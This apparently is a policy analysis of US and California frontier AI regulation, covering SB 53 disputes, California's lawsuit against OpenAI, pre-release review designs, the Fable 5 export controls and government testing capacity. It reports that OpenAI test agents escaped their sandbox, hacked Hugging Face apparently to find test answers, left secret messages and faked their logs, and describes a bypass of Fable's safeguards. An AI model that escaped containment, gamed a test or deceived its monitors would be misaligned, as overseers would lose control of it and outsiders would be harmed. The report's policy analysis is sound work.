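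OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

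A court would find this dispute fairly hard to settle, because it would have to decide what an unclear sentence meant and perhaps how autonomous the model was. OpenAI's clarification also helps show good faith if the state accuses it of making a false statement about compliance, but it would not excuse any breach of the framework itself.

The September accusation is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, committing to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project therefore alleged at least three violations.

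OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and that the newer document showed how that work matched legal requirements. OpenAI had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that this framework does not assess loss of control, so those tests could not replace the missing assessment.

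A lawyer could check most of this in an afternoon by searching three documents for a number. If the framework promised to assign tiers and they are missing, the state has a good case without calling an AI expert. OpenAI's best defense may be that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. At $1 million per violation, three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

Neither accusation establishes that OpenAI broke the law. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

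### What documents cannot reveal

Comparing documents finds contradictions in what a company publishes. If a company reports a false figure consistently, the public needs another source.

Employees are one such source. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes widening what they can report as the Act's major success. Before SB 53, a developer could often ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who exposed this might not have qualified for protection.

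Before filing a lawsuit, an attorney general who suspects a violation can subpoena a company, requiring it to hand over documents and answer questions. Private shareholders cannot see a company's internal files that early. But officials still need to know what to ask for, and a company can answer slowly or narrowly.

Accidents can also expose a false or missing statement, particularly when they harm an outsider who is free to talk. California learned about the most serious AI incident of 2026 this way.

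### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its agents for hacking ability when they escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May, weeks before the July intrusion, that models under test had reached the internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It told the public on 16 July, before anyone had announced whose agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. In a longer report on 26 August, it conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

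California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. On 30 September he announced a subpoena that also covered other incidents, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued on 16 November.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the California emergency office that receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". His answer shows how the state reads the law, but OpenAI may have sent in a report anyway. The public can't check because such reports are confidential.

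Three of the Act's four kinds of incident clearly do not fit, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, and it has several elements. Arnold and Llerena went through them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), soon after the intrusion.

| Element | Does the intrusion fit? |
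|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Unclear in July, more likely after August |
| It did so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | Probably, since the agents escaped their test environment |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably, since OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception |
| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed, and the hardest to prove |

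Arnold and Llerena doubted the deception element because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

People also disagree about the exemption for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording seems to support their reading. The Act exempts only an evaluation designed to produce "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI set out to measure something else.

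The remaining question is whether catastrophic risk increased. One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents attacking a real company without human direction shows that a much worse attack has become more likely. Arnold and Llerena thought the link to mass injury or a billion dollars in damage was weak. The state's reading is therefore defensible, but other readings are possible. New York and Illinois define the deception category the same way, so their laws will have the same problem from January 2027.

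As Arnold and Llerena point out, the test also requires a developer to file a report only if the model was deceptive and the risk has already grown, although an official usually needs a report to learn whether either is true. Even then, the report has to include little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state would not have learned from such a report about the warning in May.

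On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the Act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

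That definition would clearly cover Hugging Face. But it would leave out an incident confined to the developer's own systems, even if a model switched off the monitoring there. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of more incidents, such as any that are unexpected or reveal a security failure. They would let an agency adjust the list as it learns which events matter.

### California's lawsuit

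The emergency office thought SB 53 did not require a report, but Bonta sued under older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, so the state does not appear to be seeking SB 53's penalties. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over practices that another statute makes unlawful.

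No court has ruled on the state's allegations. The unfair competition claim rests partly on allegations that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The nuisance claim concerns conduct and would not depend on whether OpenAI had misled anyone. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

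The claim about constant oversight looks like the easiest part to prove, if OpenAI put it in those terms, because a court can compare the statement with the monitoring records. The date of the statement will matter a great deal. OpenAI may have had good reason to believe it in April, but it would be much harder to defend in June, after an internal team had seen the models reach the internet.

California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and it depends on what counts as losing control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to that phrase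 in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She thinks it confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task that people had given the AI.

The public learned the higher figure of 80 incidents from the state, which shows what an investigation can add to voluntary disclosure. The gap between 27 and 80 does not prove that OpenAI lied, because no law clearly required it to publish every incident. The state would have to show that OpenAI gave people the impression that 27 was the total.

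According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe the full set of incidents and of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If these allegations are true, the attorney general of the most populous state could not get a full list of incidents from a company under investigation. Now that he has sued, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce it.

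OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cited OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems broke into places they should not have, which supports his point about the industry but does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

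The state also disputes how well the new safeguards work. It alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before a person stepped in.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It has named two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. A court could instead count each misleading statement, or each time someone received one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the marketing involved so many separate communications.

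The court orders could matter more than the fines. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money it obtained unfairly. It also wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the state wins these orders, a judge will have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. A case that began partly with misleading statements could then require a court to make the same technical judgements as direct review, with fewer specialists.

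### What a review before release could have seen

A government review at the point of release would probably have missed this incident. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model carried out most of the activity, so its review would not have happened yet. The agents also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products. A reviewer who tested the version meant for customers would have learned little about how OpenAI handled the version without safeguards.

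One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on general release that summer. OpenAI had first spent weeks discussing possible misuse with federal officials, as Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reported. Those talks were not a formal review, and they seem to have focused on what customers might do with the models, whereas the danger came from what the models did while OpenAI was testing them.

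Reviewers would have had a better chance if they had inspected the test environment or read its logs from late May on. They would have needed access long before release and the authority to ask what OpenAI had done about the first escape. The outside researchers who investigated in August lacked that authority. They could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and Mission Local reported that they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. That left the attorney general to determine what OpenAI knew and when.

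### When a lie pays

A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if it expects a lie to cost more than it earns. In its simplest form, the condition is:

chance of detection × (fine + other losses) > gain from the lie

A company caught making a false safety report can face a fine and other losses, such as lost customers, legal fees and private lawsuits. Suppose a false report lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $10 million. The chance of detection is 50 percent, and the fine is $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation. To deter the lie, the expected cost must exceed $10 million, so the total cost if it is caught must exceed $20 million. The fine accounts for $1 million of that, so the other losses must exceed $19 million.

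The table repeats the calculation for other chances of detection. In the last column, a court also makes the company give up the $10 million.

| Chance of detection | Other losses must exceed | If the company must also give up the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $99 million | $89 million |
| 25% | $39 million | $29 million |
| 50% | $19 million | $9 million |
| 90% | $10.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 100% | $9 million | Nothing |

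Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not be enough by itself. The fine barely changes most of the figures, while making the company give up its gain reduces the losses needed by $10 million in nearly every row. SB 53 does not provide that remedy, which makes it easier to understand why California used an older law.

The example probably makes the law look stronger than it is. A gain of $10 million is small for these companies, and a lie should count as "detected" only if the state notices it, decides to sue and wins. If the state notices half of all lies but wins cases over only half of those, the chance of detection falls to 25 percent, and the other losses must exceed $39 million.

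On the other hand, a company could commit several violations at once, and a developer that sells to banks and governments might lose far more than $19 million if they stopped trusting it. Nobody has good evidence on how many customers would leave.

The condition also assumes that the company knows the truth, and heavier fines could make it less willing to look for problems. California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a rival that recorded fewer incidents, or published none, gave prosecutors less evidence. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that the state gets the information without punishing whoever found the problem. A legislature could also require a minimum level of monitoring and fine a company more heavily for hiding an incident than for reporting one.

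## How direct review of a frontier model works

A government that reviews models before release doesn't have to wait for someone to expose a company's lie. But it must decide matters that a disclosure law leaves to the company, such as which models to examine and what should happen when one of them changes.

### The steps of a review

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has nearly finished a new model, and the law now requires a government review before release.

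Direct review needs a trigger that determines which models are reviewed. A computation threshold is easy to check but would probably miss small, capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities is circular, because someone has to test a model for those capabilities before anyone knows whether it must be reviewed.

Alder then notifies the agency, which needs time to find testers with the right skills and security clearances. A week is too short. Six months is long enough, but Alder would be describing a model it hasn't finished training and can't fully predict. If the law requires notice only before a release, the agency may never hear about a model that Alder keeps for its own researchers.

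The testers need access to the model with its safeguards on, to see what a customer could do with it, and with them off, to see what a thief could do after stealing the weights. They also need Alder's test logs and an engineer who can explain them. The agency has to confirm that the model it tests is the one Alder will sell, because Alder could defeat the review by handing over an earlier version.

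Government testers might use the model to attack a copy of a water utility's control software and succeed five times in ten. To interpret that figure, they need to know how much time and skill a real attacker would have. The figure can also mislead them, because a model may behave better in tests than in actual use.

The agency has to judge the result against a standard, and the choice of standard can decide the case. If the law bars any model that succeeds in more than one attack in ten, Alder's model fails. But suppose the law bars only models that make attackers much more capable than they already are, and models already on sale succeed four times in ten. Alder's model then passes, because it adds only one success in ten. This second rule seems sensible because attackers could use a competitor's model if the agency banned Alder's, but it allows each new model to be slightly more dangerous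 than the last. Five approved releases could take the success rate from four in ten to nine in ten.

The agency can refuse permission, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as limiting the model to vetted customers. To choose well, it has to weigh the model's benefits, which include helping the people who defend water utilities, against the attacks it could enable. Officials may lean towards refusal if the public blames them for disasters but never notices when a useful product arrives late. They may lean towards approval if the company matters to the economy or to national defence.

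If the agency refuses approval, Alder can appeal. Whoever hears the appeal must understand the tests well enough to recognise a bad judgement, and some of the evidence may be secret. A court that takes nine months may rule on a model that is no longer in demand. People who think the agency was wrong to approve the model may be unable to appeal unless the law gives them that right.

After release, Alder will keep changing the model, perhaps by training it further, giving it new tools or rewriting its safeguards. If every change needs a fresh 30-day review, Alder can't quickly fix a flaw in the safeguards. If only substantial changes need one, somebody has to define "substantial", and Alder could make many small changes that add up to a large one.

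### Approval before training

The most demanding design starts before the model exists. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite proposals from 2023 and 2024 to require licences for training advanced models, deploying them or operating large data centres. The idea had support inside the industry. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who had publicly backed approval regulation, along with Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND.

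*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a procedure, which it adapts mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft:

- Before training, a developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computation applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model and the timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
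- During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets each one.
- After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions for lawful use and the safety measures that must continue.

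One requirement for Alder might be that its model, with safeguards on, succeeds in no more than one in a hundred attacks on industrial control software. Alder might propose to show this by having outside experts make a thousand attempts. Both sides agree on the test before anyone knows the result, which prevents Alder from switching to an easier test after failing and the regulator from tightening the requirement after Alder passes.

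*Certified Safe* acknowledges that the list of requirements would have to be comprehensive, and that each would need a reliable experiment. It also warns that companies might use unapproved models internally, that a computation threshold might cover safe models, and that the process could slow American developers.

### A mandatory review with a deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, the government would review models later and for fewer dangers. The Commerce Department would write rules on which models to cover. Developers would then have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, access to a covered model before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about training, safety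 tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, which it could extend by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could also release it if the government failed to finish the review on time. The bill has gone to two House committees.

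The deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also lets a developer release an unreviewed model if the agency is busy. If the NSA can complete two reviews a month and five developers submit models on the same day, it will have finished four after 60 days, and the fifth developer can release its model unexamined. Under *Certified Safe*, that developer would have to wait. A developer might also benefit from responding slowly to the agency, unless the 60 days start only when the agency has everything it asked for.

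Drug regulation began with a similar rule. The 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962. The 1962 law also stopped drugs from going on sale merely because the FDA had not objected in time.

### Voluntary testing

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies must set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order applies to models that meet classified thresholds for hacking ability, according to ML Strategies, so the public cannot tell which models officials want to see.

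Voluntary testing began before the order. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it in the Commerce Department. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. Neither body can stop a release. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that, as of June, Congress had not formally authorised CAISI. The draft Great American AI Act would do so and authorise $100 million a year for it, but its standards would stay voluntary.

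| | *Certified Safe* | American AI Security Act | June 2026 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the review start? | Before training | Before release | Before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners |
| Who has to take part? | Developers above a computation threshold | Developers of models covered by Commerce Department rules | Nobody |
| Who runs the tests? | The developer, with checks by the regulator | The NSA | Government agencies |
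| What must the model satisfy? | A list of requirements written during training | The NSA's recommendations | Nothing |
| What if officials haven't finished? | The developer waits | The developer may release the model after the deadline | The developer may release the model |

Only *Certified Safe* would clearly have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The regulator it proposes would already have been checking the security measures around that model. Under the bill, OpenAI would not yet have had any obligations to the NSA.

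Voluntary testing also has advantages. Companies can share early results without giving an opponent evidence to use against them, and testers can try new methods without every mistake becoming a legal dispute. But a company can withdraw when the tests become inconvenient, which is when the government needs them most.

### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly

People who want AI to require government approval often call for "an FDA for AI". Political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell examined what that would require. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing and a veto based on the results.

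Each power strengthens the other. A company that needs permission has to test the way the regulator wants, and usually tests more than it would have chosen to. It also has a reason to build a good reputation with the regulator, because it expects to submit more products in future. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that the system works for medicines because of conditions that AI mostly lacks.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
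|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that developers and customers keep modifying |
| Companies the regulator can identify and observe | Known sponsors with staff who deal with the regulator | A few known developers, plus many companies that adapt their models |
| Harms that tests can measure | Known side effects, with rates from trials | Harms that nobody may have seen or imagined |
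| Tests the regulator can observe | Registered trials in clinics | Private tests, sometimes poorly documented |
| No easy way around the regulator | Prescriptions, insurance and drug enforcement | Secret, foreign or stolen models |

A frontier model is hard to define as a product because small changes can alter its risk. A customer can train the model further, or connect it to software that lets it act for hours without supervision. The regulator then has to decide whether the result is a new product, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about the others. This second question is easier in medicine, where doctors can combine the experience of thousands of patients who all took the same drug.

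Uncertainty about the harms is a deeper problem. A drug trial can estimate the risk of liver damage, a common worry with new drugs, but no comparable trial can estimate the chance that a model will help somebody start a pandemic. Doctors know how to detect liver damage and how serious it can become, and if 6 patients out of 3,000 in a trial develop it, the regulator can estimate a risk of about 0.2 percent.

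Carpenter and Ezell distinguish this from an even worse situation, in which regulators cannot list the possible harms at all. AI testers often try to cope by imagining attacks, much as financial regulators imagine economic shocks in a stress test. But before the 2008 crisis, officials' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A model that fails its tests can still cause harm if somebody steals the weights and uses them, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody. The regulator may therefore have to control training and security as well as sales. A model built in a country with weaker rules could also hurt people in one with strict rules, so Carpenter and Ezell think international coordination matters far more for AI than for medicines.

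They still say that approval might become workable, and that drug regulation took decades to develop. The 1906 drug law let officials inspect most medicines and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. Review before sale came in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as researchers improved their methods for running trials. AI regulators could similarly start with reports and registration, then use what they learn to define products and improve tests. Large training runs also need a great deal of computing power, which data centre operators can detect, so secret development may be harder than it first appears.

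Since 2024, state laws have defined a large frontier developer, and registration in New York and Illinois will give officials named people to contact. These measures make the companies easier to identify, but they do much less to address the two obstacles that Carpenter and Ezell consider greatest, the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. SB 53 still lets developers choose their own tests.

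Carpenter and Ezell also concede that learning gradually is dangerous if an early mistake could be catastrophic. Congress could still write a better law after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people in 1937, but it might not have that chance after a sufficiently bad AI disaster.

### The Fable 5 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government stopped the release of a frontier model, although none of these designs was in law. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos, for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards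 before the launch.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

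The concern came from Amazon, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

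On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported, but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

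Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set out the terms in a letter, which said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson add in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that it did not authorise compulsory preclearance.

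The government had access to the model and could test it. CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. But there was no public standard, so other developers could not learn from the case which kinds of bypass would lead to a ban, or how often a safeguard may fail. They also could not rely on government testing before a launch, since Anthropic had gone through such testing and still had to withdraw its model three days after releasing it.

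Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability. It might score higher on ease of use, because it apparently involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The published outline does not settle how to combine the scores, so honest reviewers could still disagree about a case like this one.

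### Is using a model an export?

Commerce imposed the restrictions through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that officials had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown (2026). A 2018 statute lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation fits the order awkwardly, because the ban also covered French customers with no link to such users.

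A more basic difficulty is that giving a customer access to a model may not count as an export. Export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An employee who receives the model's weights has probably received the technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling the customer's access a release is "a considerable stretch", since Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

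Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules on releases inside the United States exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore doubts that the possibility of copying a model makes every conversation with it an export.

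A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, while the case was still at an early stage.

### Delay, politics and due process

Critics of direct review worry about delays. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in more than $5 billion every 30 days. A month's delay would cost it only part of that, because customers could keep paying for older models, but some might move to a competitor whose model cleared review first. Delay can also make people less safe. For two weeks in June, the Fable order kept Mythos from the cyber defenders the model was meant to help.

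Supporters can reply that a fixed deadline limits the damage, and that government testers can work alongside the company's own. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of an approval system comes from the experiments before the decision, and frontier developers already run many of those. Gottheimer says his bill is not meant to stop AI or stifle innovation, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Amodei has gone further, arguing that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. However, a 30-day hold on sales would not give researchers that time, because the company could keep training its next model.

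Political influence is a more serious worry. In March, after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's AI, the Pentagon labelled the company an unacceptable supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. No public evidence links this dispute to the June order, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding, but without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule out a link. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. Altman, who had supported licensing in 2023, objected to "the government picking the customers" but accepted extensive safety testing, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

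A statute could reduce this risk by giving the decision to a body that must apply fixed criteria and explain itself. The American AI Security Act gives the review to the NSA, which is in an awkward position because it belongs to the Defense Department, which also buys AI and had quarrelled with Anthropic. Gottheimer answers that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Politics can also affect disclosure laws, since an elected attorney general chooses which companies to sue. But the attorney general has to prove the case before a court imposes a penalty, while Commerce's order took effect at once.

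The due process objection is that a company should know the rule, the evidence against it and how to appeal before it loses its product. But officials sometimes have good reasons for speed and secrecy. If a bypass lets criminals attack power grids, a month of hearings is too long, and publishing the evidence would show everyone how to do it. A law could provide for both with a short emergency order, reasons given in confidence to company staff with security clearances, and a prompt hearing before an independent judge. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would settle who has the authority, but a company with no quick way to challenge an order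 could still be treated unfairly.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It did not get one in June, and it had little reason to sue for one, because the export control statute exempts such decisions from most of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face, and Anthropic would soon need the same officials to accept its next model. In drug regulation, depending on the same officials for future approvals encourages companies to test carefully. Where no statute sets out the review process, it also discourages companies from asking a court whether the officials had the power to act.

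## Whether governments have the capacity to review frontier models

Every form of direct review needs officials who can test a frontier model competently. The case for putting disclosure first rests on the premise that governments have too few of them. Britain has shown that a government can find such people. But neither governments nor developers can yet test a very capable model well enough to be confident that it is safe.

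### What a reviewer needs

To review a new model from Alder, the hypothetical developer, an agency would need more than clever staff.

| Part of capacity | What the agency needs | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| People | Specialists in AI, hacking, biology and chemistry | Hiring, or borrowing from other agencies and universities |
| Pay | Salaries that keep them from leaving for Alder | Special pay scales |
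| Computing power | Enough to run long tests many times | Money, or free use of Alder's own servers |
| Access | The model with and without safeguards, plus Alder's test logs | A law, or Alder's consent |
| Security clearance | Permission to see secret information about real attackers | Vetting, or staff from intelligence agencies |
| Time | Weeks with the finished model before release | A law, or Alder's consent |
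| Valid tests | Results that predict what the model will do in ordinary use | Research that nobody has finished |

Governments can use money to hire staff and buy computing power fairly directly. The costed plan for a well-equipped federal testing centre from IFP, an American think tank, implies spending roughly $6 million a year on computing. Money is less help in getting access to models. IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its limited release.

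### Four public bodies

The public bodies that test models or receive reports about them vary widely in staff, budget and legal powers. In the table, the American budget comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), as does the comparison used for the British one. The British staff count comes from the AI Security Institute's website and the European one from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. California's figures are the governor's proposals, listed in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

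| | US federal centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | No figure on its website | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | 2 posts for SB 53 |
| Money per year | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the European Commission's budget | $618,000 for SB 53 |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
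| Can it keep a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, if the model breaks EU law | No |

The American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was formerly called CAISI and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. IFP puts the centre's fiscal 2026 funding at $15 million, which includes part of a loan from a government technology fund.

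Money is only one of the centre's problems. In April the centre hired a director, and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now doubles as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House office. Senator Budd was already asking the White House in June about reports of an order to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). A larger budget would not fix this, because the centre could test a model well and still be unable to tell the public what it found.

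The British institute is better off, but it depends on the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute has no legal power to make developers share models and that its early access has been under threat. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000). Some staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars to work there. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

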